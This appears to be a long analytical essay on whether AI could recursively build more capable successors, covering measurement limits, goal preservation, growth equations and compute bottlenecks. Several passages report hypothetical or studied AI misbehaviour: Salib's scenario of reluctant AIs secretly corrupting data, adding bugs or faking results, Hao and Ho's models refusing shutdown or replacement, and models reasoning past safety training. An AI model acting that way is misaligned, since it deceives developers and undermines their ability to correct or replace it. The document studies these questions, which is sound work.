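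A theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality, sets a more general limit. Let X be some fact about the world, Y the data a model has learned from, and Z anything the model computes from Y alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the data do not show whether a drug works, the model cannot find out by writing a million essays about the drug and training on them.

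This limits what a model can learn about the world, but the model can still get better at using what it has. The 3-SAT algorithm was in a sense implicit in the definition of the problem, yet nobody had found it in decades. Zenil and colleagues accept that a system with limited computing power can become able to use information that was previously out of its reach, but they think it still needs a standard other than agreement with its own current output. Otherwise, when one family of models both makes and judges the proposals, scores may rise only because the models increasingly agree with one another.

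Checking answers gives an AI a standard for selecting its successor's training data. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 mathematics problems and gets 200 right. Training the successor on every attempt would include 800 wrong answers. If a reliable checker removes them, the successor trains only on correct solutions and can become better than the model that wrote them. Methods such as STaR use this principle.

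Real data have a similar effect, and a small share may be enough. In a simple model from Zenil and colleagues, a share α of each generation's training data comes from the real world and the rest from the previous model. Each generation keeps a fraction 1 − α of the previous one's error, so if α stays at 10 per cent, about 12 per cent of the original error remains after twenty generations. The share can even shrink towards zero, if it does so slowly enough. With real shares of a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the error still disappears in the long run, but if the share starts at a half and halves each time, about 29 per cent of the error never goes away. Zenil and colleagues present this result as a correction to the claim that the share must stay above some fixed minimum.

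The outside information can come from sources other than people. Zenil and colleagues point out that an AI could find out when it was wrong by reading instruments and running experiments, with hardly any human help. AI research suits this well, because every training run is an experiment whose result the AI did not write itself. A seed system that trains and measures candidate successors therefore avoids the closed loop that leads to collapse, but finding a reliable way to measure them is difficult.

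Judging a successor becomes more difficult as the problems get harder. Suppose a checker passes every right answer but also lets through 5 per cent of wrong ones. If the model gets 200 out of 1,000 problems right, about 40 wrong answers slip through, and 83 per cent of the accepted answers are correct. If the problems are so hard that the model gets only 10 right, the same checker lets through about 50 wrong answers, and only 17 per cent of the accepted answers are correct. A loop that moves on to harder problems each round therefore needs its checker to improve as well.

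### Abilities that are becoming harder to measure

METR's work shows the same difficulty in practice. It rates models by their time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. Early in 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve. But Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the gain over the earlier estimate could be anything from almost nothing to thirteenfold. The newer model had solved nearly all of METR's tasks. Few of them were very long, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for those.

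Timing how much faster people work with AI does not avoid the problem. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), many developers now run several agents on different tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on how long one task takes.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Two of the open-ended tasks amount to an evaluator's work, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments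 less well than people did.

Models are getting better at designing tests, however. METR rates recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while a year earlier models were "clearly below" it. The speed of improvement is hard to measure precisely because the ratings are a few verbal grades from people who read the work. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

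A company can keep its loop running by having people write the new tests. This takes more of their time as the tasks grow longer, because someone has to find out how long an expert needs for a task or read the model's output. Until models can write tests that experts consider useful, a loop without people has to rely on automatic checks and standards that people set earlier.

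## Whether the successor would keep the first system's goals

A successor could pass every test of ability and still pursue different goals from the system that designed it. People face the same problem, known as alignment, when they try to build AI that pursues the goals they intend. Misaligned AI is usually discussed as a danger to people, but it could also prevent a bootloader scenario, since a first system with goals of its own might refuse to build a successor that could work against those goals.

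### Why an AI might decline

The usual argument is that a capable AI should want to improve itself whatever else it wants, because more ability helps with almost any goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Salib replies that a more capable AI threatens its less capable maker, whether that maker is a person or a machine. He uses AIs' "wants" and "fears" as shorthand for how goal-seeking systems would behave.

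His example is an AI whose makers rewarded it for producing paper clips. It could give its successor the same reward rule, but if the rule credits each system only for the clips it makes itself, the two will compete for metal. Rewarding both for all clips does not solve the problem either, because training strengthens whatever habits earned the reward without making the rule itself a goal. The first AI may have learned to value bending metal into clips, while its successor may find that casting is faster and learn to value casting. Casting produces more clips but leaves the first AI with less metal to bend, which is the activity it values.

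In a video game, an AI learned to open chests with keys in a world that had more chests than keys. When researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

To pass on its real goals, an AI would first have to find them among billions of weights, which nobody knows how to do. Salib concludes that aligning a successor is about as hard for an AI as aligning an AI is for people. That may overstate the difficulty, since two systems with similar training probably resemble each other more than either resembles a human.

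Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains the abilities to recognise the risk, improve AI, and align the result. An AI that could already align its successors would have no reason to wait. Salib expects alignment to come last, because most people can understand the risk, a few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say".

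The order has held so far. GPT-4 could explain the risk before models were good at AI research, and alignment is still unsolved now that they are. But models that can explain the risk have not begun refusing to work on successors. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, worked on training a slightly more capable model.

### Why it might go ahead anyway

Developers can tell an AI to design its successor. Salib accepts that people might push AI past human level against the AIs' wishes, but he thinks a few reluctant AIs could obstruct them by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or faking results. The AIs would have to hide this sabotage from developers, who can compare one model's work with another's. Developers also choose which models to use, so if nine out of ten refused to design a successor, a company would give the job to the tenth.

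Conitzer tested on a small scale, as an ordinary user, whether an AI would build another model. He asked it to train the largest language model it could, and it trained a small one without further instructions. When he asked for improvements, it tried many. The AI needed no persuading, but the new model was far weaker than the AI and so posed no threat to it.

Developers might themselves hold back from starting recursive self-improvement. Conitzer models the decision as a game between two players, such as companies or countries. Starting is worth 1 to the player that does it and does expected damage r to both. If both start and the damage adds up, each ends with 1 − 2r. When r is 3/4, each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, so both start and end with −1/2, though each would have had 0 if neither had started. When r is above 1, starting hurts even the player that does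 it, so neither should start.

However, a second such process may add no risk, because perhaps either all of them would end in disaster or none would. In that case, with r at 3/2, a player should hold back if the rival does. But if the rival starts, the player loses 1/2 by joining in and 3/2 by abstaining. Conitzer compares this to two tenants of a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other may as well light some too. He thinks people should be able to agree on the safer choice, but the game shows how a developer that expects harm could still give the order to start.

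A seed system also might not care about keeping its goals. Salib's argument applies only to an AI that cares what happens in the world after its current task. If an AI only tries to complete its current task, and that task is to design a successor, its goal gives it no reason to refuse. Salib also grants that an AI that cares about its goals but not its own survival might gladly accept replacement by a perfectly aligned successor.

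A cautious AI could also begin with changes that seem safe, such as faster chips, better tools or temporary copies of itself that it deletes after each job. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved through changes to its scaffold alone. Salib regards better hardware as fairly low-risk but warns that a much faster mind might develop different priorities. Copies could become rivals if each one's goal refers to itself, as "maximise the metal that I bend" does. The AI could make small changes and undo any that go wrong, but a system whose goals have changed may not try to restore the old ones. An unchanged copy could check the newer version, as long as it could still understand it.

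### The Löbian obstacle

To be certain that its successor would serve its goals, an AI might require a proof. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies systems that approve the construction of similar systems with similar goals, and finds that a simple version of this fails for a logical reason.

Suppose the first system takes an action only if it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action serves its goal. It aims to build a successor with the same goal, axioms and proof requirement.

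1. The successor will meet situations that the first system cannot foresee, and if it is more capable, it will find proofs that the first system could not. The first system therefore can't check every proof in advance.
2. It needs a general guarantee that whenever T proves that an action serves the goal, the action really does. For each statement φ of this kind, it has to prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true".
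3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if T can already prove φ.
4. The first system therefore gets the guarantee only for statements it could prove anyway, and not for whatever the successor may prove later.

A consistent T cannot prove the guarantee for every statement, even if all its axioms are true. If it could, it would prove the guarantee for "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1.

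The first system could build a successor that uses a weaker set of axioms, which the first system can prove reliable. That successor would have to give its own successor still weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Refusing to build a successor does not avoid the problem, because the system's own later decisions will rest on the same axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the problem in simple settings but left open how a system that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

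Today's models act without waiting for proofs, so the obstacle does not stop them from building successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013. It also sketches proofs that certain agents which maximise expected benefit have no reason to rewrite themselves. The simplest proof assumes that rewards depend only on what an agent does, not on how it decides. For any plan that includes a rewrite, there is then another plan with the same outward behaviour and no rewrite, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself.

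However, that agent chooses its whole plan in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision it cannot predict. Demski and colleagues also consider an agent that decides one situation at a time, but they have to assume that its separate decisions fit together well, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". Neither result covers a seed system that builds a successor to work out things that the seed system cannot.

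### Models asked to configure a successor

Researchers have begun to ask models what they would choose for a successor. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026), an October study from Emory University, used five models whose weights anyone can download, including Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b. Hao and Ho trained separate versions of each model to identify with its weights, its current running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. Each version trained on 1,200 short questions and answers about what "I" refers to and when that thing would cease to exist. These training answers expressed no wishes or intentions.

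In the main scenario, the model has developed a much more capable successor at an operator's request. The operator will retire the old model but keep a backup. The model can train the successor to see itself as the old model's continuation, as a separate individual that puts the old model's instructions above the operator's, or as a separate individual that takes instructions from the operator.

| What the model identified with | Continuation (per cent) | Old model's instructions first (per cent) | Operator's instructions (per cent) |
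|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No added self-concept | 4 | 0 | 96 |
| Its weights | 11 | 4 | 85 |
| Its running process | 10 | 4 | 86 |
| Its model family | 48 | 8 | 43 |
| Its goal | 44 | 10 | 46 |
| Its preferences | 43 | 17 | 41 |

These are averages over the five models, each of which faced the scenario 192 times with the options in varying order. A newly trained successor can't have the old weights or be the old process, which may explain why the versions that identified with either one stayed close to the original models. The versions that identified with the model family, a goal or preferences, all of which a successor can share, chose continuation far more often.

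Hao and Ho describe choosing continuation as going against the operator's instruction. But the scenario does not specify which option the operator wants, and a successor that sees itself as a continuation might still obey the operator. The model also had no option to refuse to build the successor, so the experiment does not test Salib's prediction directly.

In another scenario, an operator proposes to shut the model down, delete its weights and give its work to another system. The original models approved 47 per cent of the time when the replacement was identical and 58 per cent when it was unrelated. Versions that identified with their preferences approved 84 per cent of the time when the replacement was identical but only 13 per cent when it was unrelated. Versions that identified with their running process mostly refused both. An AI's willingness to be replaced may therefore depend on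 whether it thinks the thing it identifies with would survive.

In another scenario, the model chose whether its successor would keep its current family, goal or preferences. Versions that identified with one of these kept it at least 94 per cent of the time. Hao and Ho interpret this as the versions' wish to continue themselves. But when three of the models configured a successor for an unrelated system, the same versions kept that system's existing family, goal or preferences in 80 to 93 per cent of cases on average. Much of the effect may therefore be a general tendency to leave things as they are.

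All of these answers are to hypothetical questions, since the models had no tools and no real successor to configure. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once. The experiment shows that a small amount of training on self-description can greatly change what a model says it would choose, but not that the model would act on that choice during months of real research. The original models' answers fit the view that a system may have no preference for keeping its own goals, though their developers may also have trained them to defer to operators.

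### Flaws that pass from one round to the next

A seed system may pass on traits that nobody intended it to have. Hao and Ho also let models adjust a successor's training data, which initially contained equal shares of six kinds of self-description. In 67 to 88 per cent of cases, the trained versions raised the share matching their own self-description to half of the data. A model could similarly pass on a flaw without choosing to, through the examples it writes or the answers it marks as good.

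A simple calculation shows how much depends on correction. Let dₖ be how far the system's goals in round k have moved from the original ones, e the new error in each round, and g the share of the old error that carries over:

dₖ₊₁ = g·dₖ + e

Nobody has a scale for measuring d, so the numbers only illustrate the pattern. If each round adds a new error e of 1 and each system passes on 80 per cent of the error it inherits (g = 0.8), the total never exceeds 5. If each system passes on all of it (g = 1), the total reaches 50 after fifty rounds. If each system amplifies it by 10 per cent (g = 1.1), the total passes 1,100 over the same fifty rounds. A system that judges its successor by its own goals will not notice an error that both share, so keeping g below 1 requires a fixed standard from outside the chain, such as human judgement or a preserved copy of the first system.

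A flaw can also appear suddenly. Yudkowsky argued that each modification should not add a separate risk of catastrophic failure, because such risks accumulate. If each round has a 1 per cent chance of ruining the goals, they have about an 89 per cent chance of surviving a dozen rounds but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred. For a 99 per cent chance of surviving a thousand rounds, the risk per round must be about one in 100,000. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is that low would take roughly 300,000 trials without a failure.

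The risk that a successor's goals will differ adds up over many rounds of redesign, so Yudkowsky wanted something like proof for changes to the parts of an AI that represent its goals. If the axioms are true, a valid proof adds no new risk at each round. Nobody can yet identify which parts of a neural network represent its goals, so the approach does not apply to current models. The total risk may be smaller if each round produces a much better model, because fewer rounds are needed.

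A chain of AI systems can keep producing more capable successors even if their goals change along the way. The chain would stop only if the change made a system unwilling to continue or worse at research, or alarmed its developers into intervening. Goal drift is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that the outcome would be good than to doubt that the scenario could happen.

Some researchers hope to control drift by having AI do the alignment research as well. Conitzer objects that once people hand over this work completely, building the AI that does it is their last contribution to alignment, and nobody outside the process will correct any flaw in that AI. He thinks automated alignment research would be better than nothing, but notes that ordinary training already has side effects that developers may not have expected. One study he cites found that models given harmless training in reasoning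 could afterwards reason their way out of their safety training.

People could stay involved by approving each successor, but Conitzer doubts that this would always give them real control. He asks whether a judge deciding on bail would ever overrule an AI that had labelled the defendant "high-risk". It would be even harder to overrule a superhuman AI's assurance that its more capable successor is safe.

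## Whether each round's gains grow or shrink

A chain of AI systems could keep its goals and its developers' approval and still run out of improvements. The argument's fifth premise is that the gains do not shrink too fast from one round to the next. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more ability an AI gains by using its latest gains to improve itself. He thought the growth of the human brain suggested that these returns need not diminish steeply, but he had little data on AI research itself. Economists and AI researchers have since expressed the question as an equation and tried to measure its terms.

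### More researchers against harder ideas

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, introduces the calculation with a toy example. One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. The first two papers make AI software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes eighteen papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles.

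If each doubling instead requires only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half and the third a little over a month. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The tipping point between speeding up and slowing down comes when each doubling requires exactly twice as much work as the one before.

### The growth equation

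The usual equation for this comes from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, L is the number of researchers and δ measures their productivity. The exponent λ describes how much additional researchers help. It is normally at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, making progress twice as fast takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage rate of improvement halves each time A doubles.

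Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed amount of compute, C. Let A stand for efficiency, the amount of research work that the software gets out of each unit of compute. The AI workforce is then L = CA, and substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = kA^(1+λ−β)

where k combines the constants. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(λ−β). Each time the software doubles, this rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so progress accelerates only if λ exceeds β. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

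| λ − β | Tenth doubling (months) | First ten doublings (months) | First twenty doublings (months) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 45 | 67 |
| 0 | 6 | 60 | 120 |
| −0.1 | 11.2 | 84 | 251 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient, and even in the last row they take only seven years. The rows diverge much more over the next ten doublings. The difference could easily go unnoticed in early measurements, since the third doubling takes 5.2 months in the first row and 6.9 in the last, and a change in staffing or chip supply could hide a gap of that size. Taken literally, the equation implies that A becomes infinite within a finite time whenever λ exceeds β, though Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this.

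Writers on the subject use r for two different quantities. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, while Forethought uses it for λ/β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, Ord's r is 1.3 and Forethought's is 2. Both pass 1 when λ equals β, but estimates of one are not directly comparable with estimates of the other.

The ratio λ/β, known as the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. Progress accelerates when returns are above 1, but how sharply also depends on β. With returns of 2, ten doublings take 45 months if β is 0.1 (the first row of the table) and about 20 months if β is 0.5.

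### Estimating the returns from past progress

We can estimate λ/β before AI takes over research, provided AI labour affects progress in the same way as human labour. If software efficiency has grown at a steady percentage rate, the growth in research effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. The growth rate of efficiency, δL^λA^(−β), stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. The returns, λ/β, are therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubles every eight months and effort every twelve, the returns are 1.5.

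Forethought collected estimates of this kind, most of them from Epoch AI. The central figure was 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for the amount of data AI needs to learn games, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems like 3-SAT. These figures leave out gains from scaffolds and further training, and do not count new abilities. Forethought estimated that each omission might raise the returns by up to a factor of two, and its best guess was about 1 to 4.

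That guess was based on a period when researchers had more chips every year. For a fixed stock of chips, Forethought lowered the guess to between about 0.5 and 2. The adjustments in both directions are judgements, and together they matter as much as the data. Forethought concluded that accelerating progress was at least decently likely if hardware stayed fixed and people did not intervene.

Later estimates also fall on both sides of the threshold, and they use different evidence. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses the number of published papers to measure research effort. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) relies on evidence from computer vision. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) combines figures for staff and compute at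 AI companies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mainly uses the fall in the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance, which determines how many AI workers a company can run.

| Estimate | Field | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Forethought, growing hardware | Several | none | 1–4 |
| Forethought, fixed hardware | Several | none | 0.5–2 |
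| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | 1 | none |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Small differences in method can move the estimated returns from one side of 1 to the other. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research effort also triples, which gives returns of exactly 1. They also list other estimates of the efficiency gain. One puts it at tenfold a year across all stages of development, which would raise the returns to 2.1. Another finds that methods for the first stage of training improve only 1.5-fold a year in small models, which would lower the returns to about 0.4. Estimates of research effort are no more certain. Ho and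 Whitfill point out that counting language papers misses ideas from other fields, such as a technique in the transformer that came from computer vision.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates how quickly such returns would speed up progress. Chan and Winter's co-authors include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times faster after about seventeen months than at the start.

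But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, even though λ is supposed to account for duplicated work, which would make the rate less than double. If λ is 1 and the ratio stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. A bigger worry is that economists have tested the equation on inputs that grow by a few per cent a year, not on a sudden increase in the number of researchers by a factor of a thousand or more.

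### How much harder the ideas get

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists. They found that research productivity had fallen in fields from farming to medicine. Keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling at its regular pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

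The philosopher David Thorstad used this finding in a broader argument in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He regards sustained, accelerating growth in machine intelligence as an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence. He expects good ideas to become scarce, some stages of the work to hold up the rest, and physical limits to stop hardware growth. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only roughly linear gains in performance, for example in chess and weather forecasting.

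The growth equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through β, so that fact alone doesn't determine whether each round's gains grow or shrink. Over four decades, the number of chip researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. The returns were therefore about 5, even though each doubling took more work than the last. Forethought gives a similar figure for AI chips between 2006 and 2022. In the economy as a whole, however, research effort has grown faster than income per person, which implies returns below 1. Returns in AI software could resemble either case.

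Thorstad's point about linear gains is harder to answer. The equation measures software by its efficiency, and a tenfold gain in efficiency might make an AI only slightly more able. A company could still run ten times as many copies, but they might all fail to solve the same problems.

Forethought accepts that the returns must eventually fall to zero, because any given hardware has some best possible software. But it sees no reason for that limit to be just above human level. Training the first AI able to do all AI research will probably take far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that better learning methods are possible. This makes a long run of improvements plausible but doesn't show that the returns will stay above 1 throughout. Most of the ranges in the table include values below 1, so the evidence still falls well short of what Thorstad asks for.

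### More AI workers or better ones

Ord observes that the standard model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. He regards it as a kind of lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Tadepalli thinks this simplification can also lead to overestimates. If only the total amount of research labour mattered, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and Tadepalli finds that implausible.

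Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do. With compute and staff fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if AI becomes efficient enough, fast enough, to supply a growing workforce, and the share of tasks that need people shrinks fast enough that those tasks do not hold up the rest. Exceeding one condition does not make up for missing the other. If AI needs a million times less compute to run but still can't choose experiments, progress is limited by how fast people can choose them. The AI workforce also stops growing if AI can do every task but becomes no more efficient, while the problems keep getting harder.

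The estimate for efficiency is the 1.07 in the table. For the other condition, Tadepalli combines the growth of METR's time horizon with the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. This gives a central figure of 3.45, and the threshold is again 1. In 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, both conditions held 49 per cent of the time. In another 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition failed. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

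The second condition may be further from secure than the figure of 3.45 suggests. The calculation assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. But METR's own results show agents doing markedly worse when people judge the whole of their work. The agents in the shadow evaluations failed because they did not start again, which has little to do with task length. If tasks that need judgement resist automation whatever their length, a longer time horizon will not be enough to automate them.

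Cunningham and colleagues show how progress can accelerate for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost 1 unit, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the cost of that process to a tenth, the total falls from 2 units to 1.1, but even making the process free would only lower the total to 1. Some processes also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. The improvements that agents now find most easily, such as faster kernels, often have limits like this.

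Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that, while people still do part of the research, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the gain since early 2025 at no more than about 9 per cent per point, though it is probably rising.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

The standard model also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that a model in which thinking alone drives progress will overstate the case for an explosion if experiments matter too. A million AI researchers with chips for a hundred experiments might not learn much more than a thousand researchers with the same chips.

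How serious this is depends on how far one input can replace the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose researchers' pay rises by 10 per cent relative to the price of compute. If companies then use over 10 per cent more compute per researcher, σ is above 1 and the two inputs are substitutes. If the increase is less than 10 per cent, σ is below 1 and they are complements. If σ is zero, the inputs are used in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers.

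Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the consequences for a fixed stock of chips.

- If σ is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, and progress accelerates when λ exceeds β, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, extra researchers always help, but by less. The condition becomes (1 − γ)λ > β, where γ is compute's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about two-thirds, which cuts the returns to a third. Their 1.89 for language models becomes 0.63.
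- If σ is below 1, research output has a ceiling, however many researchers there are. Progress can then keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Complementary inputs would rule out endless acceleration, but they could still allow a very large jump in research speed. If labour and compute start with equal weight and λ is 1, unlimited labour speeds up research by a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)). That factor is only 2 if σ is 0.5, but Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates a factor of about 30 if σ is 0.83.

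Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the wages, staff numbers and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first estimate was 2.58, which would mean compute and researchers are strong substitutes. Their second was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically distinguishable from zero. Both used the same 27 data points, each covering one company in one year.

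The calculations differ in what they count as an input. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per person. If the input is raw compute, the companies seem to have been replacing expensive people with cheap chips. But if a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest model, each experiment needed far more compute as models became much larger, and its price rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as one would expect if researchers could not do without them.

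Neither result deserves much confidence. If raw compute were the right input, adjusting for model size should not have changed the answer, yet it changed it completely. But the second calculation depends on the number of large experiments a company could run, and Whitfill and Wu fixed that number by assuming, for lack of better data, that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. The assumption may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs.

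The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. Forethought argues that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so fixed hardware can run more of them. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher could run tests of that size. Whitfill and Wu reply that this does not increase the number of experiments at the frontier, because the same improvements also go into making the frontier model more powerful. The two positions are compatible if small tests predict large results well. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, and an AI that became better at such predictions would need fewer large tests.

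Davidson accepts another argument against a tight limit. The ratio of researchers to compute has varied enormously over the years without either becoming a hard bottleneck, so σ is unlikely to be far below 1. He adds that the argument is weaker if the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has varied much less than raw compute.

Other evidence suggests that large experiments are needed. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that improve large models most also take the most compute to find and validate. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer brings much larger gains in big models than in small ones. Similarly, the weak-to-strong agents developed their method on small models, and it brought no clear gain to Claude Sonnet 4.

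If many good ideas work only at large scale, the past estimates of returns are also too high, because they attribute to researchers some progress that depended on better chips. Researchers kept finding such ideas partly because each year's bigger computers made new ones possible, and on fixed hardware they would run out of them.

An experiment inside an AI company could help settle this. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose the cheaper approach of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

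### Fast progress with shrinking gains

Progress could be very fast even if the gains shrink, because the first AI able to do all the research would suddenly increase the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and that agents use around half a million tokens for a day's research work. That is equivalent to about 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. This estimate assumes that an expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models. Forethought notes that the first such systems might need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of human thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

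Duplicated work also reduces the speedup from adding researchers. If their number grows ten-thousandfold and experiments don't slow them down, research speeds up ten-thousandfold when λ is 1 but only a hundredfold when λ is 0.5. These one-off jumps do not depend on whether λ exceeds β.

Forethought's projections start from a point at which AI has taken over the research and software becomes twice as good in a month. They leave out duplicated work among researchers. With returns of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. With returns of 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but the software still becomes about thirty times better in ten months. The tenth doubling alone takes more than a year.

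## How long each round takes

In one of Forethought's projections, AI software gets twice as good in five days. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months, and a better training recipe doesn't improve the AIs doing the research until someone uses it to train a new model. Gains that depend on new models therefore cannot arrive every five days unless training becomes much faster.

Ord points out that AI improves in steps, because the old system keeps doing the research until its successor is ready. Ord calls the length of each round the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics. The growth equation behind such projections instead treats improvement as continuous, with every gain feeding back into research immediately.

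### Ord's theorem

The continuous equation can produce a vertical asymptote, a date at which ability becomes infinite. Ord asks when a process made of separate rounds could do the same. Let Aₙ be the AI's ability after n rounds, and Tₙ the length of round n.

If every round takes the same time, there is no asymptote, however large the gains. If rounds take three months, ten years contains forty of them, and each adds a finite amount, so ability after ten years is still finite. Suppose each round adds A² to an ability of A. A continuous model of this leads to an asymptote, but with rounds of fixed length, ability stays finite even though it grows extremely fast, with the number of digits in A roughly doubling each round.

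Ord's theorem states that ability reaches a vertical asymptote if, and only if, two conditions hold:

1. The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total.
2. Aₙ grows beyond every finite level as n increases.

Both conditions are necessary. If the lengths of the rounds have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can finish by any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so ability on that date is finite. If ability never passes some ceiling, even infinitely many rounds would not raise it past that ceiling.

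The two conditions are also enough. If the lengths of the rounds add up to four years, then for any level of ability, some round takes the AI past that level for good and finishes before the four years are over. Ability therefore grows without limit as the end of the fourth year approaches.

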